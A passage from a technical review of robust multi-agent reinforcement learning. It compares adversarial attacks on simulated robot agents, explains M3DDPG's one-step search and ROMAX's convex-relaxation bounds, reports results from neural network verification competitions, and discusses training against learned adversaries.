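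Pham and colleagues compared the model-based attack with two kinds of random noise and a two-stage attack adapted from earlier work. The two-stage attack first trains an adversarial policy for one agent over a million time steps. It then searches for false observations that make the real agent act like that policy. On Ant with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the model-based attack reduced the team's reward by 66% more than the two-stage attack on average, 503% more than Gaussian noise and 806% more than uniform noise. If the model-based attack reduced the reward by 100 points, the two-stage attack would reduce it by about 60, Gaussian noise by about 17 and uniform noise by about 11.

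A more elaborate attack isn't always stronger, though. In one test on a HalfCheetah shared by six agents, a single limit applied to the sum of all the attacker's changes to an agent's observation. The model-based attack did up to 156% more damage than the two-stage attack, but only up to 37% and 42% more than the two kinds of noise, so random noise probably did more damage than the two-stage attack. In a task with simple moving particles, training never produced an adversarial policy that effectively lowered the team's reward. The model-based attack was only slightly better than noise when it targeted two agents, and clearly better when it targeted three.

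Damage on Ant was similar whether the prediction network was trained fully or only briefly on a fifth of the data, so the network didn't need to be accurate. Its error on held-out data was 0.33 after full training and 0.79 after brief training, compared with 1.241 for an untrained network.

In the team tests, an attack that looked only one step ahead usually did less damage than attacking the same agent throughout. At each time step, it tried every possible choice of victim and picked the one that brought the predicted next state closest to failure. A network that learned whom to attack did better. On the six-agent HalfCheetah, it reduced the reward by 33% more than a fixed choice and by 35% more than the step-by-step choice.

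These tests are partly relevant to M3DDPG because the teammates of an agent with false observations face a co-agent that acts wrongly. But the attacker can only produce actions that the victim's policy would choose for some nearby observation. The lost reward also includes the direct effect of the victim's bad actions, which teammates may be unable to prevent. And because the attacks differ in their objectives too, the comparison can't show how much of the extra damage comes from taking more gradient steps.

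### What 2,328 attackers found

In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, published a much larger comparison. They attacked the observations of single agents that six different methods had trained to be robust. Each agent faced 2,328 learned attackers of three kinds:

- Robust Sarsa (RS) trains a Q-network and uses it to choose the perturbations.
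- SA-RL trains a policy that outputs the perturbations directly.
- PA-AD trains a policy that picks a harmful action, then takes a gradient step to find an observation that leads the agent towards it.

The table below gives some of the results. Each attack column shows the lowest return that any attacker of that kind caused. The attackers could change each observed number by up to 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d.

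| Robot | Training method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5666 | 401 | $-89$ | 51 |
| HalfCheetah | Advis | 4781 | 4119 | 4282 | 4111 |
| Hopper | SA-ATLA | 3261 | 869 | 1452 | 896 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5781 | 1624 | 4701 | 3737 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 4627 | 3190 | 2155 | 3620 |

Testing with only one kind of attack can overstate an agent's robustness. On Walker2d, the best of 600 SA-RL attackers left the agent trained with PA-ATLA with a return of 4701, while an RS attacker reduced it to 1624. For the Advis agent on the same robot, SA-RL was the strongest attack and RS was about 1000 points weaker.

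RS found the lowest return in 10 of the 18 combinations of robot and training method, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in only 1, although more than half of the attackers were PA-AD. RS's success suggests that a critic can guide a strong attack if it is trained for that purpose and tuned against the particular victim, but M3DDPG's critic is not tuned this way.

Andam and colleagues also found that the best settings for an attacker depend on the victim. The strongest 5% of PA-AD settings overlapped little across the six training methods. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 216 attackers, so some of their agents may have looked robust only because nobody had tuned an attack against them. Averages can also hide vulnerability. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median had been defeated catastrophically by some attackers.

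The lowest of thousands of noisy averages tends to be a little too low, but this can't explain differences of thousands of points. Each average covers 1,000 episodes, so even a standard deviation of 2,000 between episodes would give a standard error of only about 63. Computing time is a bigger problem, since testing the six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. Advis, which had the highest worst-case return on all three robots, is the paper's own method.

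The study has no co-agents, so its returns don't measure how much damage M3DDPG's step misses. Its lesson about testing, which is to report the lowest return over many attackers tuned separately for each victim, applies more easily to co-agents.

### Opponents and teammates that choose their own actions

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested agents against best-response attackers, which are policies trained from scratch to beat a fixed, finished agent. Such an attacker can't alter the victim's observations or actions, but it can take any action its own body allows, so there is no perturbation radius.

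The victims were simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. In the game You Shall Not Pass, the victim tries to run past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the games, and an attacker playing as the blocker won 86%. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1%, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the attacker's success.

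The attacker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet the victim fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the victim's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. This blinded victim won 99% of its games against the attacker but lost 78% against the ordinary blocker. The attacker had therefore won by influencing what the victim saw, not by blocking its way.

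M3DDPG would be unlikely to prepare an agent for opponents that lie on the ground. It makes only small changes to what ordinary blockers do, so its training would include few such opponents.

Gleave and colleagues then continued training the victim against the attacker, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But the victim lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against a random mixture of both opponents reduced this problem, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of the games, about ten percentage points more than before. New attackers trained against the two retrained victims won at least as often as the first attacker had originally. They used a different method, lying on the ground to trip the victim, so the retraining seems to have removed one weakness and left another.

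Trained attackers can also miss a better attack. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, where falling over means losing, attackers won only 62% and 45% of games against two of the three victims. Ordinary opponents did better against both, and an attacker could in principle have learned to play like them, so its training must have missed a stronger policy. Attackers did poorly against four-legged sumo robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer joint positions with which to confuse its victim, although a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot against a learned attacker, likewise warns that attackers trained in a zero-sum game may not keep improving, so their victims become robust only to weak attacks.

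In a cooperative team, the attacker can be one of the teammates. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) took control of one agent while the others followed fixed policies. In six of their tasks, each agent controlled some of a MuJoCo robot's joints, and the attacker tried to reduce the robot's forward speed. The attacker could again choose any action available to the agent it controlled.

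The simplest attack in the comparison follows Gleave and colleagues and trains the attacker only on the harm it does. Adversarial minority influence adds a second reward:

$$r_t^{\text{AMI}} = r_t^\alpha + \lambda I_t .$$

The first term, $r_t^\alpha$, is the ordinary reward for harming the team. The second, $I_t$, measures how strongly the attacker steers its teammates towards particular harmful actions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. One network predicts how the teammates will respond, and a second reinforcement learning agent learns which of their actions would do the most joint harm.

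This attack did more damage than four competing methods in 10 of 12 tasks. Six of the tasks came from StarCraft II and had discrete actions, so the attack must have won in at least four of the six continuous-action tasks. The paper gives the returns for individual tasks only as learning curves. All the attackers controlled the same agent and could take the same actions, so the extra damage came from a better search. An attacker trained simply to lower the team's reward can therefore do much less damage than the worst case.

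A poorly chosen extra reward can weaken an attack. When Li, Guo and colleagues based the reward on a measure that also counted the teammates' influence on the attacker, the attack on a six-agent HalfCheetah did less damage than the simplest attack. The attacker could earn this reward by adapting to its teammates instead of misleading them.

They also tested the attacks on ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. Under the competing attacks, the attacking robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. Only adversarial minority influence drew another robot away from the group. Over ten trials, this attack's score, which increased with the distances between the robots, averaged 5.43 higher than the best competing attack's.

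Of these experiments, those with adversarial opponents and teammates come closest to the situation M3DDPG trains for. But the attackers could use their full range of actions over a whole episode, so the results don't measure how much harm a single gradient step misses within a small radius.

### Measuring the gap on a single critic

None of these studies compares M3DDPG's one-step estimate with a more thorough search for the minimum of the same critic. The closest comparison is a side experiment by Andam and colleagues, who tested several methods during training for finding the largest change in a policy's behaviour when its observation changes. One gradient step from a random point near the original observation gave a better estimate than ten noisy steps from the original observation itself. The starting point mattered more than the number of steps because the gradient is exactly zero at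 the original observation, as it is for a teammate already at its best action.

A similar test for M3DDPG would freeze a trained critic and sample many states from ordinary play. Let $v_0$ be the critic's value at the co-agents' nominal actions, $v_1$ its value after M3DDPG's step, and $v_r$ the lowest value that a thorough search finds within the same radius. The share of the possible harm that the step finds is

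$$c = \frac{v_0 - v_1}{v_0 - v_r} .$$

A share of 1 means the step did as well as the thorough search, and a negative share means the step raised the learner's value. States where the thorough search finds no harm have to be left out.

The two-valley critic from the previous section, $Q(x) = 4x^4 - 4x^2 + 0.4x$, shows why the radius matters. If the opponent's nominal action is 0.3, a fixed-length step of 0.1 lowers the value from $-0.21$ to $-0.38$. No other action within 0.1 does more harm, so $c = 1$. Over the full range, the lowest value is $-1.29$, so the same step does only 16% of the possible harm.

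For one co-agent with two action components, a grid of 101 by 101 points covers the whole range with about 10,000 evaluations per state. Searching over three such co-agents jointly would take more than a trillion, so the search would have to use projected gradient descent from many random starting points. The results should include the worst states as well as the average, since missing a lot of damage in a few states could matter more than missing a little in many.

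A second test would have the co-agents carry out the perturbations in the environment, using either the one-step attack or the thorough search at the same radius. If the thorough search lowers the critic's value much further than the single step does but leaves the actual returns almost the same, it is mostly exploiting the critic's errors. If it also lowers the returns further, the single step is missing perturbations that do real harm.

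Even a thorough search may stop above the true minimum, in which case $c$ overstates how well the single step does. Only a proved lower bound on the critic's value can limit this error.

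## Can the worst case be bounded instead of searched for?

If a search misses the critic's lowest value, it returns one that is too high. Convex relaxation gives a lower bound instead, though the bound may be far below the true minimum. It loosens the equations that define the critic until the minimum of the loosened problem is easy to compute exactly. Sun and colleagues built their ROMAX algorithm on this idea. It keeps MADDPG's actors, critics and replay buffer, and computes a lower bound where M3DDPG takes a gradient step.

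### Relaxing the critic

ROMAX assumes a critic made of ReLU units. Each unit receives a weighted sum $z$ from the layer before it and outputs $x = \max(0, z)$. The kink at zero is all that makes such a network non-linear. Suppose that as the co-agents' actions vary within the perturbation ball, $z$ stays between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$. The relaxation then drops the equation for $x$ and requires only

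$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le \frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

These inequalities enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU, and its upper side is the line joining the ReLU's endpoints. With $\ell=-1$ and $u=1$, a unit with $z=0$ outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.5. A unit whose $z$ can't change sign within the ball needs no relaxation, because the ReLU is linear there.

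The next step is to minimise the critic's output over all co-agent actions in the ball $\mathcal B$ and all unit outputs in their triangles. If the ball limits each action component separately, this is a linear program, which standard solvers can minimise exactly. The real network always satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the program covers everything the co-agents could do, plus some combinations of unit outputs that no action produces. Its minimum $\underline Q_i$ therefore satisfies

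$$\underline Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i) \;\le\; \min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal B} Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute the ranges $\ell$ and $u$. If a layer's inputs lie within $r$ of $c$, its weighted sums lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights and $b$ is the bias. Repeating this up to the last layer, which is called interval bound propagation (IBP), gives a lower bound on the critic without any linear program. The bound is often loose because IBP assumes every unit can take its worst value independently of the others.

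In practice, ROMAX uses a software library called auto_LiRPA to compute two bounds and mixes them:

$$\underline Q_i = \beta\, \underline Q_i^{\text{IBP}} + (1-\beta)\, \underline Q_i^{\text{CROWN-IBP}}.$$

CROWN-IBP uses interval arithmetic to find the hidden units' ranges, then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with a straight line above or below it. The resulting bound and the plain interval bound both lie at or below the true minimum, so any weighted average of them does too. The weight on the interval bound, $\beta$, can change during training. Sun and colleagues list a $\beta_{\min}$ of 0.9. If that is the lowest value $\beta$ takes, the cruder interval bound always makes up at least 90% of the average.

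### A critic with two units

A very small critic shows how the methods differ. Let a co-agent's action be a single number $a$, with

$$Q(a) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a),$$

which is just $-|a|$. The nominal action is 0 and the radius is 1, so the true minimum is $-1$, at either end of the range.

Interval arithmetic bounds each unit's output between 0 and 1 and adds the two worst cases, which gives $-2$. No action can produce this value, because whenever one unit is active the other is off. The linear relaxation accounts for this dependence by bounding the two units from above with the lines $(a+1)/2$ and $(1-a)/2$. These lines sum to 1 for every $a$, so the bound is $-1$, which is exact.

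A gradient search starts at the kink, where the ReLU has no derivative. Common deep-learning software sets the derivative there to 0, so both terms of the gradient are 0, the co-agent's action doesn't change, and the search returns 0.

| Method | Estimated minimum |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | $0$ |
| True minimum | $-1$ |
| Linear relaxation | $-1$ |
| Mixture with $\beta = 0.9$ | $-1.9$ |
| Interval bounds | $-2$ |

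The search returns a value at or above the true minimum, and the relaxation returns one at or below it, so together they bracket the minimum. Here the one-step search and the linear relaxation place it between $-1$ and 0. A better search that started slightly to one side would reach $-1$, and because this equals the relaxation's bound, it would prove that no lower value exists. With the relaxation alone, a low bound could mean either a real danger or a loose bound.

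The linear relaxation isn't always exact. For example, $Q(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, computed by two separate units, is 0 everywhere, but at $a=0$ the relaxation can set the first unit to 0 and the second to 0.5, which gives a bound of $-0.5$. Interval arithmetic gives $-1$. A trained critic is unlikely to contain exact copies, but it may well contain units that respond to nearly the same thing.

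These errors grow in proportion to the radius. With a radius of 0.1, the interval bound for $-|a|$ is 0.1 too low, and the linear bound for the cancelling pair is 0.05 too low. The errors also grow with depth. Suppose an input lies within 0.1 of 10, and each layer makes two copies of it, doubles one and subtracts the other. The number never changes, but interval arithmetic widens its range to 10 ± 0.3 after one layer, 10 ± 0.9 after two and 10 ± 2.7 after three. Linear relaxation stays exact here because no unit changes sign. Where units do change sign, ranges that are too wide produce larger triangles in the next layer, so the errors of linear relaxation usually grow with depth as well.

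### Training on a mixture

ROMAX doesn't train the policy on the bound alone. It maximises a weighted average of the ordinary value and the bound:

$$\max_{\theta_i}\;\mathbb E\Big[(1-\kappa_i)\, Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i}) + \kappa_i\, \underline Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i)\Big], \qquad a_i = \mu_i(o_i).$$

The critic's target uses the same mixture at the next step, with target networks:

$$y = r_i + \gamma\Big[(1-\kappa_i)\,Q_i'(\mathbf x', a_i', a_{-i}') + \kappa_i\,\underline Q_i'(\mathbf x', a_i')\Big].$$

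With $\kappa_i = 0$ this is MADDPG, and with $\kappa_i = 1$ the learner trains only on the bound. Training with values in between resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' mixture of clean and perturbed images.

Sun and colleagues keep $\kappa_i$ below 1 for stability, since the bound may be very loose early in training. Another reason to do so is that looseness accumulates through the critic's targets, just as a search's errors do. With $\kappa_i = 1$ and ROMAX's discount of 0.99, a bound that is always 0.1 below the critic's true minimum leads to a total shortfall of 9.9. A uniform shortfall wouldn't change which actions look best, but looseness varies from state to state, so the learner may avoid some states merely because the critic is hard to bound there. The paper doesn't report the value of $\kappa_i$.

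In the actor update, ROMAX centres the perturbation ball on the actions that the co-agents' current policies would choose, but takes the actions in the ordinary term from the replay buffer. For old transitions the two sets of actions can be far apart, and the bound then isn't guaranteed to lie below the ordinary term.

ROMAX needs no step size, which Sun and colleagues present as an advantage because M3DDPG is sensitive to its own. But ROMAX instead needs a radius, a $\kappa_i$ for each agent and a schedule for $\beta$. Averaged over several seeds, a ROMAX iteration took only 1.08 times as long as a MADDPG iteration. However, the networks were small, with 64 units per hidden layer, and if an iteration includes simulating the game, the time both methods spend on simulation makes the relative overhead look smaller. ROMAX agents outscored M3DDPG agents in the paper's matches.

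### What does the certificate cover?

Maximising a lower bound on the worst-case value doesn't necessarily maximise that value, although Sun and colleagues write that it is "guaranteed to be maximized". Suppose one action has a true worst case of 4 but a loose lower bound of 1, while another has a worst case and a bound of 2. Maximising the bound selects the second action and gives up 2 points of worst-case value. Relaxation can therefore make a learner too cautious, whereas one-step search can make it overconfident. The bound does guarantee that the critic's value for the chosen action can't fall below 2 within the ball.

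The mixture weakens even this guarantee. In the two-unit example, the ordinary value is 0 and the linear bound is $-1$. With $\kappa_i = 0.5$, the training objective is $-0.5$, although the co-agent can force $-1$. Using the interval bound of $-2$ instead would lower the objective to $-1$, but only because the bound's looseness happens to offset the ordinary value's overestimate of the worst case.

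The ball is also small. Sun and colleagues list a maximum radius of 0.1, although they describe their method as finding the approximate "globally" worst situation. If actions run from $-1$ to 1, the ball covers at most a tenth of each component's range. It still excludes an opponent that can do more harm by passing on the far side of an obstacle. Widening the ball to the full range would include that opponent, but the bound would be much looser.

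If the ball is so small that no unit changes sign within it, the critic is linear there. CROWN-IBP is then exact, and so is M3DDPG's fixed-length gradient step for a Euclidean ball. Any remaining difference comes from the interval part of the mixture, which is still loose. Some of ROMAX's extra conservatism may therefore come from loose bounds rather than from dangers that the gradient step missed.

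When a classifier is trained on such bounds, its loss includes the bound, so training adjusts the weights to make the bound tighter. ROMAX's critic lacks this advantage because it is trained only to match the target $y$.

The largest gap is between the critic and the game. If the critic overestimates a situation by 5, a certified value of $-1$ is compatible with a real worst case of $-6$. A critic would give a true lower bound on the return if it satisfied

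$$Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) \;\le\; r_i + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{a_{-i}'\in\mathcal B'} Q_i(s', a_i', a_{-i}')\Big]$$

in every state and for every permitted $a_{-i}$, with the learner following its policy. Substituting the inequality into itself at each later step replaces the critic's estimates with actual rewards. If the inequality fails by at most $e$, the critic exceeds the true worst-case return by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. For $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 1.

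With $\kappa_i = 1$, ROMAX's targets lie at or below the right-hand side, so a critic that matched them everywhere would satisfy the condition. But training only reduces the average squared error on sampled transitions. Nobody checks the remaining states, and proving that the condition holds there would need a model of the game's transitions. Sun and colleagues report the rewards their trained agents earned, but no certified value for any agent.

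### What verifiers can prove in 2025 and 2026

ROMAX's bounds are single-pass estimates. Modern verifiers combine such estimates with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases wherever the relaxation is too loose. In the two-unit example, splitting the co-agent's range at 0 is enough. Between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ is zero, so even interval arithmetic, the crudest method, gives the exact minimum of $-1$. The same holds between $-1$ and 0. However, the number of cases can double with every uncertain unit.

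An annual competition tests the limits of this approach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The best tools had converged on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same approach won again. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which builds on the library that ROMAX uses, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

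The 2026 competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation without splitting. It proved only 544 properties, partly because it entered fewer benchmarks. Single-pass bounds evidently leave many true properties unproved, even though SuperSimple's are more refined than ROMAX's mixture.

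A multi-agent critic with 70 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units would have about 8,800 parameters and 128 ReLUs, fewer than the competition's collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, which have about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLUs. Tools get roughly two minutes for each property in the competition, so finding the exact worst case for one state of such a critic should often be feasible.

Exact minimisation throughout training would be slow. ROMAX uses batches of 1,024 transitions, so four agents with two updates each would need 8,192 exact minimisations per round. At a tenth of a second each, one after another, a round would take nearly 14 minutes. Larger networks are even harder. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Even with 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of them undecided, including 14% of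 those for one network.

Exact verification is better suited to testing a critic after training. If the critic's value is 10 at the nominal actions and 8 after M3DDPG's step, and a verifier proves that it never falls below 6 within the radius, the step found at least half of the largest possible drop. But verifiers can contain bugs. The competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN.

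### From one decision to a whole episode

Certifying an agent's return is harder than bounding its network's output, particularly with continuous actions. When an agent has a few discrete actions, a verifier can sometimes prove that a small change to the observation doesn't change the chosen action, so the attack has no effect at that step. A continuous action nearly always changes slightly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) bounds this change for DDPG and PPO agents, but notes that a certificate for the return must also bound how the change affects the rewards and the environment. The paper describes this as difficult for all but the simplest environments.

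Later work certified returns for single agents. Policy smoothing adds random noise to an agent's observations and uses the statistics of that noise to derive a lower bound on the agent's average return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes such bounds by convex optimisation, even for adversaries that adapt during the episode. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have better certificates under smoothing, but only for discrete actions. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) instead uses a model of the environment and tracks sets of possible outcomes to certify the total reward of an episode.

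The dynamics can also be built into the network that a verifier checks. One group of problems in the 2025 and 2026 competitions does this for safety certificates that must hold throughout a bounded state space. The tasks have two to six state dimensions, whereas four agents moving in a plane, each with a position and a velocity, have 16.

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) verifies systems of several agents with continuous controls by working backwards from a collision. For each pair of agents, the ReBAR algorithm computes a region that contains every relative position from which the two policies could cause a collision at the next step. If that region lies entirely inside the set of positions that already count as collisions, two agents that start outside that set can never collide. ReBAR computes the region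 by solving mixed-integer programs that treat each uncertain ReLU as an on-off choice.

One test used two agents that had learned to imitate a standard collision-avoidance rule. ReBAR took about 11 seconds and couldn't verify that the pair was safe everywhere. But it narrowed down the dangerous positions, and a check taking about 1.4 milliseconds could then rule out a collision at the next step from many other positions. For ten agents whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 units each, ReBAR needed about 320 seconds per pair. Checking all 45 pairs would take four hours one after another, or a few minutes in parallel.

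ReBAR requires known linear dynamics, and it certifies that agents will not collide rather than certifying a return. It also assumes that every agent follows its known policy. Agents can misjudge positions by a bounded amount, but they cannot choose harmful actions outright, whereas the adversaries in M3DDPG and ROMAX do.

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) certifies continuous actions against a different threat, an attacker that can replace messages from fewer than half of the other agents with arbitrary content. The defence, ablated message ensemble (AME), trains a policy that acts on a few randomly chosen messages. When deployed, the agent runs this policy on every subset of messages of that size and takes the median of the suggested actions, component by component.

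With nine agents, each one receives eight messages. If the policy reads two at a time, there are 28 pairs, and an attacker who corrupts two messages leaves 15 pairs untouched. These are a majority, so each component of the median must lie between values computed from uncorrupted messages. Reading three messages at a time would give the policy more information, but only 20 of the 56 triples would be untouched, so the guarantee would fail.

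AME's guarantee extends to the return, minus a constant that depends on the environment and is smaller when the dynamics are smooth and the honest messages agree. But AME relies on an agent being able to outvote false messages before it acts, which it can't do with a co-agent's movements. A certificate against perturbed actions therefore also has to bound how those movements affect the game.

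## What if the adversary is trained as a policy of its own?

M3DDPG computes a new perturbation for each transition it samples, then discards the perturbation. A learned adversary is a policy with its own network, trained with reinforcement learning to lower the learner's reward. It acts in the environment during training, so the replay buffer records what happens after many harmful actions in a row, whereas M3DDPG's critic has to extrapolate to such situations. Most research on learned adversaries comes from single-agent control, where the adversary pushes a robot or tampers with its motor commands.

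### From control theory to a second player

The idea of a second player comes from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that judges a controller by how strongly disturbances can affect it. If $w_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$ and $y_t$ measures how far the system strays from its goal, the criterion is the worst ratio between the two:

$$\sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\sum_t \lVert y_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert w_t \rVert^2}.$$

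Requiring this ratio to be at most some number $g^2$ is the same as requiring $\sum_t \big(\lVert y_t\rVert^2 - g^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2\big) \le 0$ for every disturbance. The second form defines a game in which the disturber's reward is the squared error it causes minus $g^2$ times the squared force it applies. With $g^2 = 4$, a push of 0.5 carries a penalty of 1, so it increases the disturber's total reward only if it adds more than 1 to the squared error.

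Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Lee and Lee explain in *Taming the Adversary* (2026) that the original control-theoretic games give strong guarantees but are intractable for systems with more than a few dimensions. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues scaled the approach up with neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL, 2017). Its adversary applies external forces and receives the negative of the learner's reward, with no penalty for the force it uses. The two policies take turns training, each for a number of episodes while the other stays fixed.

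### Two ways to corrupt an action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the learner's own action. Let $a$ be the learner's action, $b$ the adversary's, $u$ the action that the environment carries out, and $p$ the adversary's strength, between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic model, the adversary sometimes takes over completely:

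$$u = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\ b & \text{with probability } p.\end{cases}$$

In the noisy model, it always has partial control:

$$u = (1-p)\,a + p\,b .$$

With $p = 0.1$, a learner action of 1 and an adversary action of $-1$, the probabilistic model executes $-1$ one time in ten, while the noisy model executes 0.8 every time.

The two models have different consequences for deterministic policies. Let $Q(s,u)$ be the value of executing $u$ when both players choose optimally afterwards. In the probabilistic model, the expected value of a pair of choices is

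$$(1-p)\,Q(s,a) + p\,Q(s,b).$$

Each term contains only one player's action, so the learner's best action doesn't depend on what the adversary picks, and the learner gains nothing by hiding its own choice. A deterministic policy can therefore be optimal. The learner takes the action with the highest $Q$, but these values already account for later interference, so a robot that might lose control one time in ten should learn to walk further from a ledge.

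In the noisy model, the value is $Q\big(s, (1-p)a + pb\big)$, which can't be split this way. Suppose the reward is $u^2$ and both players choose numbers between $-1$ and 1. With $p = 0.1$, if the learner always plays 1, the adversary can play $-1$ and hold the reward to $0.8^2 = 0.64$. If the learner plays 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, its expected reward is $0.81 + 0.01b^2$, which is at least 0.81. Under the probabilistic model with the same reward, always playing 1 guarantees 0.9, and randomising can't improve on that. M3DDPG's critic also combines the learner's action with the adversary's, so its deterministic policies can guarantee less reward than randomised ones, as in the noisy model.

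### What a learned adversary gains and risks

A learned adversary can plan over the episode, and it learns to do so from attacks it carries out. Its observations can also be restricted to what a real opponent would see. In the physical deception game, an adversary that can't observe the target landmark can be fooled, so the learner still has a reason to practise deception.

Perturbing actions in the environment doesn't require a learned adversary, though. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while a gradient search altered each action before the environment executed it. The search ran until the action stopped changing, then shrank the total change to fit a limit of 1. Under this attack, agents trained this way averaged 2.39 and ordinary agents averaged 0.74,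 where scores below 1 meant the lander had crashed or flown out of view. Without an attack, both averaged 2.21. Training with a second version, which limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of the sum of its components, lowered the unattacked score to 1.74. The agents met the same kind of attack in training and testing, so these scores don't show how they would fare against an adversary that plans.

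A learned adversary that is undertrained can miss much stronger attacks, as Gleave and colleagues' sumo attackers did even after millions of training steps.

Training can also cycle. In the earlier one-move game, where the learner receives $(a_1 - a_2)^2$, suppose the adversary currently plays 1. The learner's best reply is $-1$. In the next block the adversary moves to $-1$, the learner switches to 1, and the adversary returns to 1, which restarts the cycle. Each block improves one player's result against its current opponent, but the learner's guarantee stays at 0, including for the single policy saved at the end. An even mixture of the learner's policies from the whole cycle would guarantee an expected reward of 1.

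An adversary may also become too strong too early. If it quickly learns to knock a walking robot over, the learner will get most of its experience lying on the ground. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the states that a simulated walker visited during RARL training. In many of them, the walker had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed, which are poor conditions for learning to run.

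### Searching the critic for longer

One way to avoid these problems is to give up the adversary's network and search the critic more thoroughly. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do this for perturbations of a single agent's own action. They argue that training an adversary needs extra samples and computation that may be too expensive. Their worst-case critic learns from the target

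$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} Q'_{\text{adv}}\big(s',\, \mu'(s') + \delta\big),$$

which has the same structure as M3DDPG's target. However, several steps of projected gradient descent estimate the minimum. The paper proves that repeating the exact version of this update leads to a policy's value against its best possible adversary. The proof doesn't cover errors from the gradient search or the neural network.

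The OA-TD3 algorithm builds on TD3, a successor to DDPG with two critics. It trains ordinary critics alongside the worst-case critic and updates the policy with a weighted mixture of their gradients. When the two gradients conflict, the algorithm removes the part of each that opposes the other. For example, the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ have an average of $(0,0.5)$, which makes no progress on the first objective. The correction changes them to $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$, whose average, $(0.25,0.75)$, improves both objectives.

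Nie, Fu and colleagues tested the policies on simulated robots. For their strongest attack, they trained a new worst-case critic for each finished policy and used it to search for harmful perturbations. The table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the return under this attack. The column for Tessler and colleagues shows the better of their two models in each test.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | Tessler and colleagues | OA-TD3 |
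|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

Policies trained against Tessler and colleagues' learned adversaries did badly on Ant and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the attack reduced such a policy's return by 54%, compared with 70% for TD3, but mainly because its return was already low without the attack.

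OA-TD3 had the highest average return on every robot, both with and without the attack, but its lead is less secure than this suggests. On Walker2d under attack, it beat random action noise by only 108 points, while the reported errors were more than 300 points for both methods. The attack also closely resembles the one used to train OA-TD3. Part of the improvement comes from the gradient correction rather than the worst-case critic. Without the correction, OA-TD3's unattacked return on Hopper fell to 3073, slightly below ordinary TD3.

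### Changing what the adversary wants

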